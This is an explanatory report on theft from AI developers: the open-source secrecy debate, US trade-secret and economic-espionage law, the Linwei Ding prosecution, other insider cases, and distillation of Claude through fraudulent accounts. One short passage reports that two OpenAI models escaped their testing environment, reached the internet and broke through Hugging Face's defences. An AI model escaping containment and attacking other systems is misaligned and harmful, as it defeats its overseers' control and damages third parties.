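# AI espionage cases and what they show about research secrecy

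## What counts as AI espionage, and what is the argument about?

AI espionage is the theft of unpublished information from companies that develop artificial intelligence, usually for the benefit of a competitor or a foreign government. In the best-known American case, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied documents about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with technology companies in China. Cases like his are now part of a wider argument about how much AI research should stay secret. People who want more secrecy cite them as proof that China is taking American work, while their opponents cite them as proof that secrecy doesn't work.

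The case and the argument came to public notice in the same week of March 2024. Two Silicon Valley investors were arguing on X about open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, had defended the company against a lawsuit from Elon Musk, whose complaints included its retreat from openness. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open source. On 2 March Khosla asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reproduces the exchange.

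Andreessen replied on 3 March, accepting the comparison "for discussion". If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, then OpenAI should have armed guards, constant internal surveillance and vetted staff. Instead he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", where a spy could bribe the cleaners to stick USB devices into laptops. He himself assumed that China had fully penetrated all such American labs and was downloading their research and code every night. On these premises, he argued, the government must nationalise OpenAI at once. On 6 March the Justice Department announced Ding's indictment.

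Andreessen made the call to nationalise only to show that Khosla's analogy leads to a ridiculous conclusion. In a follow-up post, he called every part of the scenario absurd and said that AI is mathematics and not a nuclear weapon, that companies and open-source developers should be free to pursue it, and that the state should not take over AI companies. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, likewise reports that he wanted no government intervention and was mocking OpenAI's turn to closed development.

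Andreessen probably did mean the claim about weak security. He had made it seriously a few weeks before, in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen on 30 January (Conversations with Tyler, 2024). In the excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event* (2024), he describes the same trick with the cleaning staff and concludes that open code is safer than hidden code. He offered no evidence for the nightly downloads. Ding's indictment, three days later, described a much narrower case, in which one Google employee copied files into a personal account.

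The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. Khosla wanted the most advanced AI kept closed, but he also agreed that the labs needed better protection, which the government should both supply and require. Andreessen wanted open source left alone. They differed over what follows if the labs leak. One answer is to stop the leaks, and the other is that closing research off mostly keeps it from honest readers, since the spies have it anyway.

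Andreessen's firm has stuck with the second answer. In an April 2024 podcast transcribed by Podchaser, Andreessen or his partner Ben Horowitz complains that big AI companies want the government to stop open development but fail to keep Chinese spies from stealing chip plans. A later episode summary, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), goes further, claiming that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". That claim infers leaks from employees' nationality, which is not evidence of theft. The dispute continues. The summary of a July 2026 episode, by Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Ben Horowitz*, refers to a growing push to restrict open models.

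### How AI knowledge reaches a rival

Theft is only one of four routes, and each carries different things.

A thief may be a hacker, who breaks in from outside, or an insider, an employee or contractor who misuses their access. Either can steal anything the company stores, including documents (such as chip designs) and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model). Whoever copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Thieves can also steal algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building or training AI models, if someone has written them down. Know-how, the practical judgement of people who have done the work before, is harder to get from a stolen file.

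Rivals can learn from a developer's published papers without stealing anything, though papers include only the methods their authors choose to describe. Some developers also release open weights, which are model weights that anyone may download, so rivals can obtain the model itself. The developer may still withhold the training data and much of the training method.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A rival sends the stronger model a large number of questions, stores the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires only the access an ordinary customer has, not the model's weights. One of the speakers on the April 2024 podcast recommends the technique to start-ups as a way to get a very smart model at much lower cost. Distillation transfers ability but not chip designs, source code or the original weights, though the replies may give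 hints about how the developer trained the model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute* mentions that the Trump administration denounced China for reverse engineering American models, which is distillation or something close to it.

Finally, engineers who change jobs take their know-how with them, and that is mostly what the new employer is paying for. Nobody can memorise the weights of a large model, but an algorithmic secret that took months to find may fit into a few sentences.

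### Lab lockdown and publication restriction

People who want more secrecy tend to ask for one of two things, or run them together.

Lab lockdown means tighter security inside AI companies, including narrower access to files, monitoring, staff vetting and isolated computers. Google already had a moderate version when Ding was copying files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the company restricted the relevant trade secrets to employees whose work concerned them and automatically reduced network access for staff who travelled to certain countries, including China. Andreessen's mock programme of clearances and armed guards would be an extreme version.

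A publication restriction is a rule or policy that delays the release of research papers, code or model weights, requires a review first, or bars release altogether. A company can impose one on itself, as OpenAI did when it began to publish less and less of its research, a decision that Khosla defended. A government could impose one by law, such as a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models. During the March 2024 quarrel, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that some people were lobbying governments to ban or limit open-source AI, some of them citing military and economic security.

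Lockdown is meant to stop theft. It may also limit what departing employees know, if the company kept them away from other teams' work, but it can't remove the skills they learned on the job, and neither can publication restriction. Publication restriction is meant to close the route through papers and open weights, and it does nothing about a thief who already has access to the files. Neither measure does much about distillation, because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers query it. Stopping distillation would take checks on customers and limits on how they use the product.

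### The two crimes

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two U.S. federal crimes for stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage, under section 1831 of Title 18, means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents. Trade-secret theft, under section 1832, requires no link to a foreign state. In ordinary speech, people call both crimes espionage, which causes a good deal of confusion. The comparison below draws on the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

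| | Trade-secret theft (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Stealing, copying without authorisation, or knowingly receiving a trade secret; attempt and conspiracy | The same |
| Information covered | A trade secret related to a product or service in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce | Any trade secret |
| Beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent |
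| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Not an element |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Usual maximum fine for an individual | $250,000 | $5 million |

Under both sections it is enough that the thief had the benefit in mind. Nobody need actually have profited.

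The row on beneficiaries matters most for AI cases. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a company in China is a foreign instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it. A prosecutor who can show that an engineer stole files for a private start-up in Shanghai has a case for trade-secret theft, but economic espionage also requires proof of what the engineer intended or knew regarding the state.

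Ding's case split at that point. In August 2026, the trial judge threw out his economic-espionage convictions but left the trade-secret convictions standing, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Such a ruling is called a judgment of acquittal, which means the judge finds that no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence presented.

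The requirement in the commerce row was once a greater obstacle to prosecution. In 2012 an appeals court read an earlier version of section 1832 as covering only secrets tied to products that the owner sold or meant to sell. Congress broadened the wording that December. The change helps AI companies because much of their valuable software runs only on their own machines.

### Why published work cannot be a trade secret

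Both crimes require a trade secret. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

Reasonable measures to protect a secret can fall well short of perfect. The Congressional Research Service describes a case about Goodyear's tyre-making machines in which an appeals court cited a fence, a security checkpoint, confidentiality agreements and a ban on photographs. The court added that a company need not withhold information about its machines from the employees who use them. But the measures must suit the secret's value. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived manual for prosecutors, warns that information open to any low-level employee of a very large company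 might not qualify as a trade secret.

This explains why the indictment against Ding spends several paragraphs on Google's guards, door badges and network logs. Prosecutors had to prove that the company had tried to protect its secrets. If a lab's security really were the Swiss cheese Andreessen describes, it would be harder to rely on the criminal law, because a defence lawyer could argue that the lab had no trade secrets to steal.

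Published information meets neither part of the definition. An owner who prints a method in a journal has stopped keeping it secret, and competitors can look it up. Disclosure at a conference can have the same effect, and the manual cites a ruling that even a brief anonymous posting on the internet could be enough. Since 2016 the test has been whether people who could profit from the information know it or can readily find it, so a training trick that every major lab already uses is not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it. A rival who reads a paper or downloads open weights therefore commits neither crime.

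However, a distinctive combination of public elements can still be a trade secret, so a lab could publish many of its techniques one by one and keep legal protection for how it combines them.

The same law is less clear about the remaining routes. The manual rules out prosecuting people for using the general knowledge and skill they picked up in a job. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department holds that someone who memorises a particular trade secret and then exploits it can be guilty, though such cases are hard to prove without a paper trail.

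For distillation, the relevant wording is the U.S. Code's definition of "improper means", which excludes reverse engineering but includes misrepresentation. Questions sent through an honest customer account look more like the former, and questions sent through accounts opened under false names look more like the latter. (The definition belongs to the rules for civil lawsuits. The criminal sections have their own wording, which covers obtaining a secret by fraud or deception.)

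### Chip smuggling and AI hacking

Chip smuggling often comes up in discussions of AI espionage, but it is a different offence from stealing chip designs. It means getting advanced AI chips to buyers whom American export controls bar from receiving them. The smuggler moves hardware and nobody learns a secret, so better file security would not prevent it. The two are easy to confuse because some of the documents in Ding's case were chip designs, and the Commerce Department, whose remit includes export controls, helped to investigate him. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the deputy attorney general also spoke of technology siphoned off "for unlawful export".

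Using AI to hack others is different again, because the AI is the tool rather than what is stolen. The two are easy to confuse when the victim is an AI company. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a case in which two OpenAI models got out of their testing environment, reached the internet and broke through the defences of Hugging Face, another AI company. This was a serious security failure, but it was a test that went wrong, not a rival's attempt to obtain Hugging Face's secrets.

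## What did Linwei Ding take, and what did the courts find?

### Two jobs at once

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, which gave him access to confidential documents about them. By 2020 he was talking to a recruiter in China. According to The Wire China's account of his trial, the recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies in 2021 and early 2022, with little success. One thought he had too little experience with GPUs, the graphics chips that many companies use to train AI models. Another worried that his skills were too specific to Google's systems.

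In April 2022 the recruiter introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data security start-up. They spoke by video in May. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to a personal Google account, and from May through July he uploaded nearly 600. In June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. When Yuan asked him in August to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal document library, Ding put it off until he was back in China, saying that the documents were confidential but the knowledge was not.

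While still employed by Google, Ding was in China from late October 2022 to March 2023 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he and Yuan planned to buy a large number of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They pitched to three venture firms in April 2023, and all three declined. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on how the system would work. Ding left Rongshu at the end of April, and the uploads stopped on 2 May after a year.

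By the end of May he was acting as chief executive of his own company, Zhisuan, which he incorporated in Shanghai that October. It planned to develop a cluster management system, software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme founded by the former Microsoft executive Lu Qi. Prosecutors later said that his demonstration video showed Google's technology and that he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president to supply his own reference. MiraclePlus accepted him and agreed to invest in return for 7% of the company.

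On 24 November 2023, when Google still didn't know that Zhisuan existed, Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing. He claimed in his slides that fewer than ten people in the world could build a computing platform of this size, and that Zhisuan would replicate Google's platform, upgrade it and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

### How Google found out

About a week later Google's security team noticed one of Ding's uploads but misjudged his motive. On 2 December, again in China, he had uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the team suspected that he was changing jobs and might try to recruit colleagues. On a video call on 8 December, he told an investigator that he had kept the files as a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's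 non-public information. The investigator closed the case, and the more than a thousand files Ding had uploaded earlier stayed in his first account.

Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024 and resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December someone outside the company, whose identity isn't public, told Google about the Beijing presentation. Google cut off his network access within about an hour, searched its logs and found the earlier uploads. The next morning Ding got into the building on a guest badge and deleted thousands of the files from his work laptop before Google locked it.

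Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January. Agents searched Ding's home the next day, the day before his flight, and a week later they searched his two personal accounts and found the files. They interviewed him during the home search, but the jury never heard what he said, because a judge ruled that he had not felt free to leave and that the agents should have read him his rights.

Google's systems had recorded the uploads, so investigators could reconstruct them quickly once they looked. Detecting them beforehand was harder because the company's software tracked about six million uploads and downloads a day. To flag suspicious ones, it relied partly on contextual markings, such as a document's author or the internal folder it came from. Ding had copied the material into notes and turned the notes into new documents, which lacked the original markings.

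A second safeguard failed because Google did not act on a mismatch between the locations of Ding's badge and laptop. Ding had asked an intern to swipe his badge at the office in California while he was away, and his laptop was connecting from China. The U.S. Department of Justice lists a check for this kind of mismatch among Google's precautions. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work against insider threats had been "horrific".

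### What was in the files

Published figures for the size of the theft vary, and most of them count different things. The first indictment, in March 2024, cited more than 500 files, and Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) still gave that number in June 2025. The superseding indictment of February 2025 raised it to more than 1,000. At trial the government said the total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

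Prosecutors alleged that 105 of those documents, totaling 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets, so the trial was about one in twelve of the documents he uploaded. These are presumably the "more than two thousand pages" mentioned in the Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

The indictment sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories:

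- the internal specifications of Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself
- the design and performance of TPU chips, machines and systems
- the software that manages TPUs and shares work among them
- the machines that Google builds around GPUs bought from another company
- the software that connects those GPUs
- a chip for Google's own network card, which moves data quickly between machines
- the software for that card

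Most of this material is design documents. The indictment doesn't describe any of it as model weights or as the method for training a particular model. A rival with all of the documents would know a great deal about how Google builds the supercomputers that train its models, but wouldn't have the models themselves. The information was also commercially sensitive. Reuters reported that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to make it less dependent on Nvidia.

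### The trial

Ding was tried in San Francisco in January 2026. His lawyers admitted that he had taken notes and started a business in China, but denied that the two were connected. That left the jury to decide whether the documents were trade secrets and what he had meant to do with them.

The prosecution's experts testified that the files would let someone "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's report on the closing arguments, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, thought it very implausible that anyone could use the 105 documents to replicate even parts of the system. Both sides may have had a point, since good design documents can save a capable team years of work without being enough to rebuild the machine.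 There was no evidence that anyone had tried to build anything from the files, so neither opinion has been tested in practice.

The defence also argued that Google had not kept the information secret, because more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, some carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. The point about patents is legally the most damaging, since published information is no longer secret. The claim about access also contradicts the indictment, which said that only staff whose work concerned the secrets could see them. The jury still convicted Ding, but it had to mark which documents it considered trade secrets, so the verdict does not necessarily mean that all 105 were.

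To prove intent, prosecutors relied largely on timing. They told the jury that when potential investors asked for more technical detail, Ding uploaded more Google documents. But they offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them afterward. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and that the government was asking jurors to speculate. This defense was stronger against the espionage charges than against the theft charges. Ding had copied Google's designs while raising money for a company that promised to replicate them, and jurors could fairly infer from this why he copied them.

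On 29 January, after about three hours, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one of each for every category of documents. In the Justice Department's press release, the FBI's Roman Rozhavsky called it the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges", a claim that held for less than seven months. Within days, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, repeated the claim in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), which described Ding as stealing the technology on behalf of the Chinese government.

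### Why the espionage convictions fell

At a hearing in April 2025, trial judge Vince Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the espionage charges go to trial.

Ding had asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the economic espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed nothing to one. In June 2025 Chhabria ruled that the law requires neither, only the intent or knowledge described earlier. Such cases don't have to involve a spy agency either. In *United States v. Zheng* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a General Electric engineer for conspiring to commit economic espionage with turbine technology meant for companies in China.

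The charges survived at that stage because of an internal Zhisuan memo about selling services to public universities and local governments. If Ding meant to serve state bodies with stolen technology, he could have meant to benefit them. Chhabria was much more skeptical of the broader theory that Ding wanted to advance China's national AI goals. It seemed "dubious" to him that Ding had intended to help the Chinese state rather than to benefit himself from an opportunity the state was offering.

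After the verdict, the argument was about timing, because Ding had to have the required intent or knowledge when he committed the theft. The charged thefts ran from June 2022 to April 2023, but nearly all the evidence connecting him to the Chinese state came from autumn 2023. That November, he sought investment from Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, and his slides listed the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon as a prospective customer. He also circulated a presentation that cited national AI policies. Around the start of December, he applied to a Shanghai talent programme, a government scheme to attract skilled people from abroad, and wrote that he would help China develop world-class computing infrastructure.

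Prosecutors tried to close the gap in two ways. First, they argued that if Ding was courting state bodies in November 2023, a reasonable jury could conclude that he had planned to do so since May 2022. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that Chhabria called this "too great a leap" at a hearing in May 2026. His objection is strong, because in May 2022 Ding was an unhappy employee talking to a data-security start-up, and Zhisuan did not yet exist.

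Prosecutors also argued that the crime included Ding's December 2023 download of the files from his cloud account to his personal computer. By then he was certainly dealing with state bodies. Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen could count as stealing them. He also said that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. Fondo said they could have fixed that at trial "with a few sentences", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Some of the failure may therefore lie in how the government argued its case, though Chhabria's first objection might have remained even if prosecutors had presented the download as a theft.

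That June, Chhabria also rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360. On 29 June, he refused Ding a new trial but put off deciding whether the government had proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts and upheld his convictions on the seven theft counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the central passage of the order, in which Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. At most, Ding had developed an intent by late 2023 "to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria called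 the case a rare one in which prosecutors had won a conviction without sufficient evidence on one element of the crime.

He also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This bears on intent, because it is harder to infer a long-term plan to serve a government from the acts of someone who seems to have had no settled plan. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, likewise point to Ding's timing and ineptitude.

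In an earlier case, Walter Liew, a California businessman, stole trade secrets from the chemical company DuPont and sold them to Chinese state-owned companies. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017) describes how an appeals court upheld his convictions. Ding's case involved no sale and no state buyer.

The espionage acquittal was narrow. Prosecutors failed to prove that Ding had the required intent or knowledge while he was copying the files. They also never proved that he was working for China, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports, but they didn't have to. The ruling did not decide what he would have done with the files had he caught his flight.

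### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though some other reports give the fine as $25,000. The prison term was far below the maximum for a single theft count, so Chhabria evidently did not consider the case close to the worst of its kind.

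The executive branch took a harder line on 19 October, when the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which targets foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. They were Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, two of its investment funds and a related partnership. According to the Treasury's sanctions notice, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the measures against the two funds and the partnership freeze their property and ban all transactions with them except importing goods. Rongshu, which was recruiting Ding when the uploads began, is not among the five.

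The law requires a significant theft but no link to a foreign government, so the acquittal did not prevent the sanctions. The State Department found that Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, but this was an administrative decision that no jury has considered. China's commerce ministry objected strongly to the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

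In October the State Department seems to have described the case as theft, not espionage. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), which summarises the department's statement, refers to a conviction for stealing confidential technology. But the department exaggerated the technology, claiming that Ding had offered to replicate Google's "superintelligence" infrastructure, whereas the prosecutors had spoken of AI supercomputers. Two months after the acquittal, Voice of America, the US government's own broadcaster, still reported that Ding had been convicted of economic espionage, according to the translation published as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

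The Justice Department is appealing Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts, according to ABC News, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government can appeal the acquittal because the jury had already convicted him on those counts, so the appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

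## What do the other cases and the FBI's warnings add?

Ding's case is the best-documented theft from an American AI developer. The table covers eight other cases in which court papers, a company's statement or an established news outlet confirms at least that the accusation was made. Of these, only Xiaolang Zhang's has ended in a conviction, so most of the rows describe allegations by prosecutors or companies.

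| Case | What was at stake | Route | For whom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple (2018) | Circuit-board schematics for a self-driving car | Insider | **Foreign company:** XPeng, which denied involvement | Pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft; 120 days in prison |
| Jizhong Chen, Apple (2019) | Manuals and schematics for the same project | Insider | **Foreign company:** a Chinese car developer where he had sought a job | Pleaded not guilty; still pending in February 2024 |
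| Weibao Wang, Apple (2018) | Source code and designs for autonomous systems | Insider | **Foreign company:** the US arm of a Chinese firm | Flew to China in 2018; indictment announced in 2023 |
| OpenAI's internal forum (2023) | Details of AI designs in employees' posts | Hacker | **Unknown:** OpenAI suspected no foreign state | OpenAI did not alert the FBI |
| Xuechen Li, xAI (2025) | Information about the Grok chatbot | Insider | **American rival:** OpenAI, according to xAI | Judge twice dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI; xAI sued Li separately |
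| Chang Liu and others, Apple (2026) | Hardware secrets | Insiders | **American rival:** OpenAI, according to Apple | Civil suit |
| Samaneh Ghandali and two others, Google and other firms (2023) | Security designs for phone processors | Insiders | **Foreign state possible:** files opened in Iran, but no government recipient named | Indicted in February 2026 |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (2026) | Conversations in an executive meeting room | Insider with a hidden recorder | **Foreign state possible:** Saudi ties alleged, but no spying charge | Pleaded not guilty; released on bond |

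### Apple's self-driving car

Xiaolang Zhang was leaving Apple for a Chinese start-up that made electric cars with autonomous features, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024). Fortune (2022) reported that Apple's security staff found he had moved 24 gigabytes of data to his wife's laptop, and that cameras had filmed him taking circuit boards and a server from the lab. Agents arrested him in 2018 before he could board a flight to China. The indictment, announced in the US Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018), centred on a single 25-page document.

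Zhang's 120-day sentence looks light even beside Ding's of just under a year, but it is a poor measure of how serious the theft was. The hearing minutes, US District Court for the Northern District of California's *United States v. Xiaolang Zhang* (2024), record that the government itself asked for a reduction under the sentencing rule for defendants who help prosecutors. The judge also ordered three years of supervised release and $146,984 in restitution.

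Prosecutors charged a second Apple engineer, Jizhong Chen, with trade-secret theft in January 2019, though Laursen (2019), in *Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Secrets*, called the charge industrial espionage. Chen pleaded not guilty, and his case was still unresolved five years later, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024).

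The third engineer, Weibao Wang, may have taken the most. His indictment lists six trade secrets. Prosecutors say he took the first, the "Entire Autonomy Source Code", in August 2016, five months after Apple hired him, and the other five in April 2018, around his last day. More than four months before he left, he had signed a contract with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company developing self-driving cars, and he hadn't told Apple. Apple discovered the downloads when it checked its access logs after he left. Agents searched his home that June, and he told them he had no travel plans. He flew to Guangzhou the same night, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets*.

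All three cases resemble Ding's in that an engineer with prospects at a Chinese company allegedly took an American employer's files. Prosecutors charged none of the three with economic espionage. The cases are good evidence that people take American technology to Chinese competitors, but they concern cars and show little about what the Chinese state does.

### OpenAI, xAI and Apple

The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI came closer to the secrets that matter most for advanced AI. A hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. Drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, Jackson (2024) writes in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023.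 They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they did not tell the FBI because they did not think a foreign government was involved.

After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, as Fortune (2024) reported. His warning may have been right, but the intrusion was weak evidence for it. A state's hackers could presumably have read the same internal discussions of AI methods that this outsider did, but the intrusion did not show that any had.

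In other cases the alleged beneficiary was another American company. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot to take to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI a month later. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the second suit in February 2026, writing that xAI had identified eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time but no misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

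xAI tried again in March with an amended complaint and lost again in June. Lin found that asking a candidate about past projects was a routine part of hiring, and warned that xAI's theory could make employers liable whenever they did it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports. Her rulings cleared OpenAI on the facts alleged and did not settle what Li took. Li is a Chinese national, as South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* notes, yet the company he was accused of helping is American.

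Apple (2026) has since accused OpenAI employees who used to work at Apple of "a pattern of theft". One of them, Chang Liu, spent eight years as an electrical engineer at Apple and left for OpenAI in January 2026. The dispute is about hardware, not AI models, but it would look like a typical AI espionage case if the new employer were in Shenzhen.

### Possible links to Iran and Saudi Arabia

In February 2026 prosecutors announced charges against three Silicon Valley engineers, two sisters and the husband of one of them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, they copied files on processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies. Google's systems noticed one sister, Samaneh Ghandali, in August 2023 and the company cut off her access. She then signed an affidavit that she had shared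 nothing outside Google. (Ding would sign a similar false statement four months later.)

Prosecutors say the couple then began photographing their screens, taking hundreds of pictures over several months. The night before a trip to Iran in December 2023, Ghandali allegedly photographed about 24 screens of another company's secrets. The photos were allegedly opened on one of her devices while she was in Iran. Software that tracks uploads wouldn't detect photos taken of a screen. But the charges are trade-secret theft and obstruction of justice, not espionage, and prosecutors have not named anyone in the Iranian government who received the files. The secrets concerned processors for mobile devices, so this only loosely counts as an AI case.

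The evidence of a state connection is stronger in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. On 30 September 2026 the company found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI installed a camera, which a few days later filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket.

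Prosecutors say that the Saudi government paid for the original tickets for Alfozan's wife and son, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. His lawyer replied that the officer was a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. A member of the Saudi royal family had also tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative. But prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

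Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, and was troubled that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. In November, Tse released him on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had told Tse that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites CNBC. Alfozan's ties to Saudi officials look real, but he would also have such ties if a foreign AI programme wanted to hire him. He is charged only with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

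OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. No public case shows a foreign state taking the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. The forum hacker didn't reach such weights, and Ding's files didn't contain any.

### Copying without theft of the weights

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

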